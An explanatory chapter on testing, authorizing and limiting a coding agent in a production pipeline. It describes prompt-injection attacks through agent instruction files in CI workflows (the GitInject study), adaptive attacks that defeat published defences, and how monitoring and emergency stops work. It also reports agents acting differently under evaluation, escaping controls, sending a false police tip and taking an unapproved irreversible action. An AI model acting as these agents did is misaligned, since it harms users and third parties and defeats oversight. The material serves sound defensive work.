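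The low score before the new tests is more informative than the high one after them. The earlier tests seemed healthy and were written partly to prove that the verifier could refuse, but they left two-thirds of its refusals untested. Fixing known faults did not change that, because a test for a known fault usually exercises only the check that failed. This is only one case, but the same explanation could apply elsewhere.

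Deleting refusals also can't reveal a missing one. Of Hill's four forgeries, three avoided refusals that were among the 75 survivors, so the measurement identified the right areas. The fourth worked because the verifier had no rule requiring a check for every evidence file, so there was no statement to delete.

D'Erme later found another such gap by replacing an evidence file with a symbolic link to an identical file outside the bundle. The verifier followed the link, found matching bytes and accepted the bundle, although it was supposed to confirm that all the evidence was inside it. Hill reproduced this on the version that had scored 143 of 143.

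The invoice company's gate has the same kind of gap because its policy doesn't limit the number of deployments per hour. All 15 controls would give their expected results, and removing conditions one at a time would not reveal the missing limit. Engineers are more likely to find it by asking how the billing service could fail than by testing the rules they already have.

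## Independent testing before deployment

The invoice company's developers wrote both the gate's policy and its 15 controls, so a risk they overlooked is probably missing from both. Somebody else should test the coding agent and the gate before the agent's requests can reach production, much as an outside engineer tested Hill's verifier.

### What makes a tester independent

*SP 800-53, Rev. 5*, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines independent assessors as people who assess systems impartially. They are "free from any perceived or actual conflicts of interest" in building, running or managing the system, or in deciding whether its controls work. They don't assess their own work, act as managers or employees of the organisation they serve, or take its side.

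For a pipeline, this comes down to four conditions:

- The tester chooses the tests. Developers tend to choose risks they have already dealt with.
- The system stays fixed during the test. The developers hand over one version, and a tester who helps repair a fault leaves the retest to someone else.
- The developers don't control the tester's pay.
- The tester can report a bad result without the developers' permission, to someone who can stop the deployment.

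At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected to the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Blind tests are one remedy. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a government programme that evaluates models on blind data sets, so developers can't prepare for the questions.

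Payment is harder to arrange. NIST suggests keeping a system's owners out of the contracting, so at the invoice company the finance director might hire the tester. For the large AI developers, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends borrowing rules from established kinds of auditing, such as public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. It concedes that there are few experts and that many of them own shares in AI companies.

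A tester can also gain from finding faults. Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, says in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* that its staff made a client's agents break their rules 68% of the time. The figure may be accurate, but it comes from the seller and is reported without the number of attempts or the rules that the agents broke.

NIST allows independent testers to come from another part of the same organisation, and lets the official who authorises the system decide how much independence the risk requires. If a company is so small that the developers must test their own system, independent experts can review the results instead. This is weaker than independent testing because even if reviewers find mistakes in the tests that were run, they may not notice that others are missing.

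Having an outsider repeat the developers' tests has the same weakness. If the outsider runs the 15 invoice controls and gets the same results, the company knows that its developers reported them honestly but learns nothing about gaps in the controls, such as the lack of an hourly limit on deployments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes outside work that confirms a developer's claims from work that adds an independent method or missing expertise. All are useful, but only a tester with different methods or knowledge is likely to find what the developers missed.

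Independent testers can know the system in detail. NIST describes a standard penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, as starting from an analysis based on full knowledge of the target. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that companies often resist giving that much access to their models, but that more data or computing power can make some important audits possible without it. The invoice company probably can't give a tester access to the inside of a model it rents, but it can provide the gate's code, the policy, the agent's instructions and a copy of the pipeline.

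### GitInject

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues built *GitInject* to test coding agents in real pipelines. The agents review pull requests or answer issues without a project member approving each run. In September 2026, a code search on GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's tool for this purpose, although a mention doesn't show that a project uses the tool in a vulnerable way.

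Each test run has six steps:

1. The program creates a temporary public repository with a real workflow, some code and any secrets the workflow needs.
2. It puts the attack text into a pull request, issue or file.
3. It triggers the workflow, which runs on GitHub's own machines.
4. It waits for the run to finish and collects the logs.
5. It checks what happened, for example whether a secret appeared in a public comment.
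6. It deletes the repository.

Where possible, the program checks the state of the repository to determine whether an attack succeeded, instead of relying on the agent's account, because a successful attack could also change that account. Some attacks aim to make a reviewing agent overlook a flaw, which leaves no trace in the repository, so a language model judged those and the researchers checked every reported verdict themselves.

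The study tested eleven attack scenarios and five workflows from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The researchers ran 23 combinations of attack and workflow five times each. Fifteen attacks worked, and every provider was open to at least one high-severity attack in the tested configurations. The researchers used the published GitHub workflows with one change. Google's workflow normally withholds secrets from outsiders' pull requests, and they switched it to a documented option that makes the secrets available and carries a security warning.

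The most serious attacks used configuration files. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests. The program around the model loads this file first and presents it as coming from the project's owners. But to review an outsider's pull request, the workflow copies the outsider's version of the project onto the machine, including any instruction file they have added or edited. The agent then treats the outsider's text as the owners' instructions, so the outsider can influence how the agent reviews their changes.

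This is an error about trust in the surrounding software, and the model cannot reliably detect it. The researchers separated the software's effect from the model's by giving the same model the same instruction in a pull request's description and in a configuration file. Across seven models and two attacks, the attack failed in the description but worked in the file in 10 of the 14 comparisons. One attack told the reviewing agent to leave a certain kind of problem to another team. The agent then did not report a security flaw that it had reported when the file was absent.

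A better model may help, but not reliably. The newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both configuration-file attacks, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed both. Two attacks per model are too few to show a trend.

Two of the attacks also worked in all five runs on the code-hosting service GitLab and on Hugging Face, with Claude Code as the agent. The researchers then had a model reword each attack ten times. Every reworded version succeeded in the configuration file and failed in the description, so the result didn't depend on one phrasing, at least for the single model they tried.

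They tested countermeasures on the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and on five ordinary review tasks to measure the cost:

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave GitHub's access token on the machine's disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the commands the agent can run | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown text files, including the instruction files | 3 | 4 |
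| All three of the above | 2 | 4 |
| Start the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four of the above | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

The change to the token takes one line and had no downside in this test, so every project should make it. Restricting commands stopped credential theft, but not attacks on the reviewer's judgement, which need no commands. Removing Markdown files blocked the configuration files in the test, but also hid genuine documentation changes from the reviewer. It may also miss other attacks, because some agents load instructions or tools from other types of file, which the test did not cover.

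Two attacks still worked against the first three measures combined. One misled the reviewer through the pull request's description, and the other ran up the project's bill with very long input, costing up to $1.11 per pull request. Limiting the agent to trusted authors stopped both, but mainly because every attack in the set came from outside the trusted list. The restriction also denies outside contributors the automatic review that the project set up for them.

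The last row of the table could mislead a company that relies on human approval. Without permission to merge, the agent can't merge a bad change by itself, but it can still leak a secret or publish a misleading review that a hurried person may accept. The invoice company's threat table already includes a safer control, loading settings only from reviewed code. That control should also cover the agent's instruction files.

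### Live tests and simulations

Most tests of prompt injection use simulated tools. When the agent asks to run a command, the test program returns a prepared or invented answer. This is fast and cheap, while a live *GitInject* run usually takes one to two minutes. But the simulation may omit whatever decides the outcome on a real machine.

Isbarov and colleagues adapted ten attack tasks for three simulators: InjecAgent, ToolEmu and AgentDojo, which Progent's developers also used. They combined each task with five models and two kinds of work, then kept the 69 combinations, or channels, that they could run both live and in all three simulators. Fourteen of the 69 attacks worked live.

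| Method | Working attacks found (of 14) | Working attacks missed | False alarms (of 55) | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| Always predict that the attack fails | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

The last row is a baseline that uses no simulator and predicts that every attack fails. It is right for 55 of the 69 attacks, or 79.7%, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu did exactly as well. AgentDojo had the lowest agreement but was the only simulator to find any working attack. On the Matthews correlation, which gives no credit for always repeating one answer, AgentDojo scores about 0.15 and the other two score 0.

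Most of the misses occurred because the simulated machine lacked a credential that an earlier step in the workflow may have left on the disk of a real GitHub machine. Without that credential, even if the model follows the attacker's instruction, the command returns nothing and the test records a failed attack. The false alarms occurred because the simulator let the agent read a secret or contact an outside address, while the real machine had hidden the secret or blocked the connection.

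The researchers point out that these three benchmarks weren't designed for this setting, and that a simulator with a more faithful copy of the machine would do better. Six of the ten tasks they chose depended on something that exists only on a real machine, so the miss rates show what can go wrong and aren't a general measure of the simulators.

Live tests can mislead too if the tester has the wrong permissions. A language model suggested an attack on a workflow that repairs failing tests, and it worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because when a change comes from a fork, GitHub withholds information the workflow needs. The researchers dropped the attack because an outsider couldn't have used it.

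Simulating attacks takes few resources, so the invoice company could try many that way, then run the promising ones on a copy of its pipeline. It should also run some that failed in the simulation, because 10 of AgentDojo's predicted failures turned out to be successful attacks. The copy needs the same settings and network limits as the original, but separate test credentials. The tester should attack it from an account with no role in the project.

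### What a clean result shows

Suppose a tester gives the agent 300 tasks and finds no failures. The agent's true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for 300 tasks to miss it. If each action fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

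```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)      (roughly 3/n when n is large)

for n = 300:   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%
```

An agent that reads files, runs commands and sends requests for many developers could easily take 10,000 actions a day. A 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures a day, and the clean test can't rule out that rate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day that the bound still permits |
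|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The company would need about 11 million trials without a failure to show by testing alone that the agent would fail less than once a year. Setting fixed limits on what a failure can do takes much less work.

The calculation has two conditions that are easy to break. The trials must be independent, and repeating the same case hardly counts. In *GitInject*'s main tests on GitHub, all five runs of a given attack and model ended the same way. If the invoice company's tester ran 60 cases five times each, the evidence could be worth little more than 60 trials. The upper bound would be about 5%, which permits nearly 500 failures a day. For this reason, Isbarov and colleagues counted channels, not runs, when they compared the simulators. They also warn that even five independent failures of an attack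 would be consistent with a success rate as high as 43.4%. (They used a slightly different formula from the one above.)

The trials must also be representative of the work the agent will do. Three hundred tidy bug reports about rounding are poor evidence of how the agent will perform on a billing day, when several urgent fixes arrive at once and the logs are full of errors. The tester could draw cases at random from past work and add more of the rare kinds in which a mistake would do the most damage. The tester would need to count the added cases separately, because they don't reflect how often such work occurs.

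The bound is useful for parts of the system that behave unpredictably, especially the model. It adds little for the gate's fixed rules, because sending the same request 300 times tests them no better than sending it once.

### Attackers who adapt

Random trials can't bound an attacker's success rate, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose one wording in a million would make the coding agent request the wrong image. A test of 300 random wordings would miss it 99.97% of the time. An attacker who can watch how the agent responds and adjust the text may find that wording and then use it every time, so the failure rate under attack could be close to 100% even though the random test gave an upper bound of 1%.

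In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) bypassed 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

An adaptive test therefore lets the tester study the defence, try an attack and revise the attack after seeing the result. The company should agree on a budget of time and attempts beforehand, and the report should state it, because a clean result shows only that this tester failed within that budget. The result shows even less if the tester had no useful feedback for improving the attacks. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way to train agents against prompt injection, also tried a program that learns from earlier attempts to improve its attacks. The program received no useful feedback, so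 the researchers did not count its failure as evidence that their defence would withstand an adaptive attacker, and they limited their claim to fixed attacks.

The invoice company can avoid part of this problem by leaving the model out of one test. The tester takes the agent's place, using its credentials, and sends the gate whatever requests would do the most harm. This assumes that some attacker will eventually find words that give them full control of the agent. What they could then do depends on the gate's rules and the agent's permissions, which people can inspect. For example, the test would quickly expose the missing limit on deployments per hour. It wouldn't find harmful code inside a patch that a reviewer had approved, so the company still needs to test the agent and its reviewers with the model running.

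### What the report must contain

According to NIST, an assessment report needs enough detail for a reader to judge whether it is accurate and complete, and whether the controls work as intended. For the invoice pipeline, a short version might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a stranger's bug report cause a deployment that the developer didn't ask for? |
| Versions | The agent program, the model's full version name, the gate, the policy engine and the dates of the test |
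| Digests | The policy file, the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the `invoice` image |
| Configuration | What starts the agent, which tools and credentials it has, its network limits and every difference from the live pipeline |
| Scope | 300 different bug reports, each run once from an account with no role; a program stood in for the manager and approved everything |
| Failures | In 2 of the 300, the agent requested last week's build and the gate allowed it |
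| Tester's interests | Who chose the tests, who paid and who could change the report |
| Untested areas | Hostile packages, dishonest employees and attacks spread over several bug reports |

The digests let the company check later whether the report still describes the files in use. This doesn't work for a model the company reaches over the internet, because the company can't compute a digest of files it doesn't have. For such a model, the report can give only the version name and dates, but the company could rerun a sample of the tests from time to time to notice changes. Isbarov and colleagues note that a later run of their tests may give different results, partly because model names and workflow references change.

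Configuration often determines a test's outcome, so it isn't enough to name the tool tested, such as Claude Code or Gemini. *GitInject* is a good model. For each workflow, it lists the event that started the agent and, for most workflows, the credentials the agent could reach and the commands it could run. It also identifies the one trigger the researchers changed, so readers can see that a project with Google's original trigger would not expose its model key to an outsider's pull request.

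The reported failures should include cases that crashed or that the tester dropped, with the reasons. Otherwise, a tester could remove the awkward cases and report a clean result on the rest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes, asks evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start. If they then adjust the test, they should record each change, the reason and the effect on the results. The guidance covers automated tests of models and leaves attacks on safeguards to other documents, but this advice applies to both.

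Publishing everything could help attackers. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises a Canadian proposal that evaluators state their purpose and method clearly but withhold sensitive details, such as insights into working attacks. The invoice company's tester could put those details in a restricted annex. Isbarov and colleagues published their attacks in full, but only after telling the affected companies and waiting an agreed period.

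A tester under pressure is most likely to shorten the entry on untested areas, because a long list can make the work look incomplete. Readers can then easily mistake an omitted area for one that passed. Isbarov and colleagues write that a failed attack in their study means only that this particular attack didn't succeed, and that the workflow may still be open to others. The company learns from the invoice report's entry on hostile packages that the 300 bug reports provided no evidence about the code its build downloads every day.

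## Granting, limiting and withdrawing production authority

The coding agent has no production authority until a named person accepts the remaining risk for a stated scope. That person must answer for it if something goes wrong. The invoice company's deployment program holds a credential that lets it replace the billing program whenever a request passes the gate, and an independent tester has reported how the agent handled 300 bug reports, but neither the credential nor the test result gives the agent that authority.

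The tester can't decide whether to grant the agent production authority. In the example report, the agent requested last week's build in 2 of the 300 cases, and the gate allowed it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a wrong bill costs the company and how much the company gains from quicker fixes. If nobody decides, whichever engineer connects the last credential in effect grants the authority. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Ben Beath of the technology services company Avanade describes an internal rule that no agent goes live without a clearly identified person to contact if it breaks. He says the question of who that person is often has no real answer.

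### Authorization to operate

The US government has a well-developed procedure for decisions about production authority in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which covers the security and privacy of all kinds of computer systems. Federal agencies must follow it, and private companies can borrow from it. In its Authorize step, a senior official decides whether the risk of running a system is acceptable. If it is, the official grants an authorization to operate, which an agency needs before it puts the system into production.

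The procedure divides the work among several people:

- The system owner, who is responsible for the system, assembles the evidence. At the invoice company this could be the head of the billing software team.
- The control assessor tests whether the safeguards work. This is the independent tester's job.
- The authorizing official decides. NIST (2021) excludes the system owner from this role because of the conflict of interest, so the invoice company might choose its chief operating officer. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, it is the chief information officer.
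- A senior privacy official reviews the evidence first if the system handles personal data, as the billing program does.

The authorizing official can have a representative do the preparatory work, but NIST doesn't allow anyone else to accept the risk.

The evidence consists of the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known faults and how the owner will correct them. For the invoice company, the plans would include the threat table and the gate's policy.

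The official can then require a repair or accept the risk. To address the two requests for last week's build, the developers could add a rule that refuses any build older than the one now running. The tester would check the rule and add the new result to the report without changing the original finding. If the official accepted the risk instead, the finding would stay in the report, and staff would watch for changes that made the risk more serious.

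Rise8, a software company that reproduces the framework's text, lists four possible decisions:

| Decision | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | The system may run, under stated terms and conditions |
| Common control authorization | Several systems may rely on a shared safeguard, such as a login service |
| Authorization to use | The organisation may use a shared or cloud system on the strength of another organisation's evidence |
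| Denial of authorization | The system may not run, and the owner can correct the faults and apply again |

Authorizations are useful for agents because they can be narrow. An authorization could allow the invoice agent one deployment a day, and the official has to keep checking that staff follow its terms. However, the procedure can't ensure that the official understands the evidence. Even on a thick file, a signature means little if the official couldn't explain what might go wrong and how many customers it would affect.

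### Final, draft and voluntary guidance

The framework was written before coding agents existed, and NIST is still adapting its controls to them by preparing control overlays, which are ready-made sets of security controls and guidance for particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. Overlays for single agents and groups of agents are still proposals.

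NIST gave the project that name on 20 October 2026 because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". So "super intelligence" in recent federal documents may refer to ordinary coding agents.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends starting with low-risk tasks and widening an agent's access gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and it is the most directly relevant finished document on this topic.

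On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for handling incidents in which an agent escapes its operator's controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents, but companies that use agents can apply them too. Their definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, which it counts as instructed. The invoice company's own procedure should cover prompt injection as well, since staff often won't know the cause when they have to act.

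| Guidance | Status in October 2026 | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Management Framework, Revision 2 | Final since December 2018 | US federal agencies |
| Overlays for AI agents | Proposed | Nobody yet |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Discussion draft | Nobody yet |
| Joint guidance on adopting agents | Published in May 2026 | Nobody; it gives general advice |
| Practices for agent incidents | Published in October 2026 | Nobody; they are voluntary |

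The joint guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would keep the invoice agent out of production, because a faulty billing program can overcharge customers. Yet the guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which suggests that it allows for some organisations going further. If the invoice company puts the agent into production, its authorizing official should record the departure from the guidance as part of the accepted risk.

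### A graded path

The joint guidance recommends gradual expansion but doesn't prescribe the steps. The invoice company could expand in five steps. The numbers are proposals, and each company would have to choose its own.

| Step | Evidence required first | Limit on harm | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log only | A completed threat table and a check of the agent's read-only access | Requests go to a log and no further | The agent reads anything outside its permitted sources (switch it off) |
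| 2. Propose only | 200 logged requests, none outside the agent's task | A developer must submit each request | Developers reject more than 1 request in 20 |
| 3. Act in a test environment | Expected results from all 15 controls and no serious open finding from the tester | Invented customers, test credentials and no connection to production | The gate accepts a known-bad request |
| 4. Act on a small share of production | 50 test deployments, 5 rehearsed rollbacks and the official's signature | The new build produces 1% of bills, with one deployment a day | The agent requests a deployment nobody asked for, or a rollback takes over 10 minutes |
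| 5. Act within full scope | 60 deployments at step 4 without a failure, and a second signature | `invoice` only, at most 6 replicas and 4 deployments a day | A faulty build reaches customers, or monitoring stops |

Each condition for stepping back also applies at every later step. At steps 4 and 5, a manager still approves each new build.

The first two steps need few resources but still carry risk. An agent that only writes to a log can still leak what it reads, and a developer may submit a bad proposal because it looks convincing. The third step tests the whole pipeline, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. A good record in the test environment is therefore not enough to justify granting full scope.

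The fourth step limits the number of customers a mistake can affect. Suppose the company sends 6,000 bills an hour on a billing day, a new build gets every bill wrong, and staff take 20 minutes to notice and stop it:

```
wrong bills = bills per hour × share × hours until stopped

small share:   6,000 × 0.01 × 1/3 =    20
full scope:    6,000 × 1.00 × 1/3 = 2,000
```

The official can understand a risk of 20 wrong bills much more easily than a general statement about model reliability. But a small share of bills often won't reveal rare faults. It would include 480 bills in an eight-hour day, and there is about a 62% chance that a fault affecting 1 bill in 1,000 would appear in none of them.

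Sixty deployments without a failure are also modest evidence, because by the calculation used for the independent test, they are consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%. At step 5, the company would rely on the limits at least as much as on the agent's record.

Increasing an agent's authority should require a person's decision, while reducing it can be automatic. The joint guidance recommends restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and never letting an agent change its own privileges. A false alarm then delays the company's work, but a fault in the monitoring program can't give the agent more authority.

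### Changes that reopen the decision

An authorization covers the system the official examined. If the company later gives the agent a new tool, the old test results may no longer apply. ATO Pathways, a guide to federal authorizations, reports that cloud providers in the US government's FedRAMP programme list in advance which types of change would affect the risk, and the authorizing official approves that list. The invoice company could write a similar list for its official to approve, so that staff don't argue about each change as it happens.

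| Change | What the company records | When a new decision is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A digest of the weights, or the version name if the company rents the model | For every new version |
| Prompt | A digest of the standing instructions | For any change in meaning |
| Tool | Digests of its program and description | For a new tool or new ability |
| Policy | A digest of the policy file | If the new policy allows anything the old one refused |
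| Credential | A digest of its identifier and permissions | If the permissions grow |
| Data source | A digest of the list of sources and who can write to them | If new people can write text the agent will read |

The record leaves out the credential's secret value, so replacing a key with one that has the same permissions changes the identifier but needs no new decision. It also leaves out the contents of data sources, because contents such as bug reports change all day. A digest of those contents would suspend the agent constantly without showing whether the risk had changed.

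The official's decision and the digests can go in one record:

```
scope:        deploy "invoice", at most 6 replicas, 1% of bills
conditions:   manager approves each new build; 1 deployment a day
accepted by:  Priya Nair, chief operating officer
expires:      31 January 2027

prompt:       sha256 91be04...
tools:        sha256 c27f5a...
policy:       sha256 08d3e1...
credentials:  sha256 f64a92...
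sources:      sha256 5b10c8...
model:        provider's version name (no digest)
```

Before each deployment, the gate recomputes the five digests and compares them with its record, which it must keep where the agent can't write to it. If a digest differs, the agent goes back to proposing until somebody has reviewed the change. A digest changes whether someone has corrected a spelling mistake or added a dangerous instruction, so a reviewer first decides whether the change requires the official's attention. The tester then reruns the relevant tests before the official signs again.

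The company can't compute a digest of a rented model, which leaves a gap at the last line of the record. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, all five digests still match. A tool that runs on a supplier's server has the same problem. The company can choose a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one and ask for notice of updates in the contract, but both measures depend on the provider.

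Rerunning a sample of the tester's cases can take days to reveal a change. Suppose an update raises the agent's failure rate from 2 in 300 to 1 in 50, and the company runs 50 independent cases a day. The chance of seeing at least one failure on a given day is:

```
before the update:   1 − (298/300)^50 ≈ 28%
after the update:    1 − (49/50)^50   ≈ 64%
```

A single failure therefore proves little. A week of 350 cases would show a clearer difference, with about 2 failures expected before the update and 7 after it. During that week, however, the agent would be using an untested model, and only the fixed limits would contain the damage. Methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment are also immature. NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on them in its workshops and literature review.

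### Expiry and emergency stop

An authorization should expire even if nothing appears to have changed, because staff leave, attackers learn and some changes escape notice. NIST has the authorizing official set an end date. An organisation can replace it with regular reviews, called ongoing authorization, once its monitoring is good enough to keep the official informed. The invoice company has little experience with agents, so a fixed period of about three months seems wiser. The gate blocks the agent's requests after the end date, so the company should avoid a date that falls on a billing day, when staff may be tempted to extend the authorization without reading anything.

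An emergency stop can't wait for a review. Its most important property is that it works without the agent's cooperation, so a message telling the agent to stop isn't enough. At the invoice company, the stop would work like this:

1. The gate refuses every new request from the agent.
2. The approval service cancels outstanding approvals and reservations.
3. The company revokes the agent's keys.
4. Staff save the logs and a copy of the agent's environment for the investigation.
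5. The billing program keeps running unless staff decide that it is faulty too.

Any employee on duty should be able to stop the agent, because an unnecessary stop only delays deployments. Restoring the agent is a more serious decision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October practices have operators confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work before they restart agents. Senior leaders must also be satisfied with the risk.

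A stop is useful only if someone notices the problem. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia and that, by Anthropic's account, went undetected for 72 days. The article recommends short-lived credentials, which limit how long an unnoticed agent can keep acting, and logs made by the system that receives the agent's actions. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such advice, but the reasoning is sound. An agent that omits an action from its own report still can't remove it from a log it has no access to.

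### Rollback and actions that can't be undone

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. The invoice company keeps the previous build and its digest, so the deployment program can reinstall it within minutes. However, the rule proposed earlier against installing any build older than the one now running would also block a rollback. The company could give its on-duty engineers, but not the agent, a separate permission to restore the last known-good build.

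Restoring the program may not restore its data. If the new build changed the format of the customer database, the old build may be unable to read it. The graded path therefore requires rehearsed rollbacks before the agent reaches production. The company also needs to be able to return the agent itself to an earlier prompt, set of tools and model version, but the provider may have withdrawn the old model.

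Some effects can't be rolled back. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and couldn't reverse the change. The harm was small, but anyone looking only for dramatic actions, such as deleting a database, would have missed it.

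The joint guidance recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility before deciding which need approval. At the invoice company, replacing a program is reversible but sending a bill isn't. The company can correct a wrong bill and refund any payment, but the customer has still received the wrong bill and may have paid it.

A delay can make more of the process reversible. If finished bills wait 30 minutes before the system sends them, staff who notice the fault after 20 minutes can delete all 2,000 wrong bills from the earlier calculation. A separate program that the new build can't change has to enforce the delay. The delay won't help with a fault that staff discover the next day, so the small share is still needed.

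### The dispute over constant human involvement

On 21 October 2026, two US officials disagreed in public about how closely people need to supervise agents. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict the tools' privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back.

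The disagreement is partly about what human involvement means. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency accepts two arrangements for AI agents in government: a human in the loop, who usually approves an action before it happens, or a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and can intervene. In either case, agencies should enable people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. Rojas's proposal resembles the second arrangement, so it still needs people with enough time to act on what they see.

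Phogat's position is stronger for actions that can't be undone, because a monitor who notices a wrong bill after it has been sent is too late to stop it. Rojas's is stronger for frequent, reversible actions. If the invoice agent made 40 requests a day and a manager spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. Approval fatigue would be likely at that rate, and the company would be paying the manager to approve requests without properly checking them.

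Waiting for a reviewer can also be a bigger problem than the work of reviewing. Suppose the agent finishes the rounding fix at 18:00 and the manager returns at 09:00. If the old program produces 50 wrong bills an hour, it will produce 750 during the 15-hour wait. An on-call manager who answered within half an hour would reduce that to 25 at most, but the company would have to pay somebody to be available every night.

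The company could instead let the agent pause outgoing bills on its own but make the new build wait for the manager's approval. Staff could release the correct bills in the morning, so a mistaken pause would be easy to reverse. A stranger who manipulated the agent could use this permission to delay bills, but not to send wrong ones.
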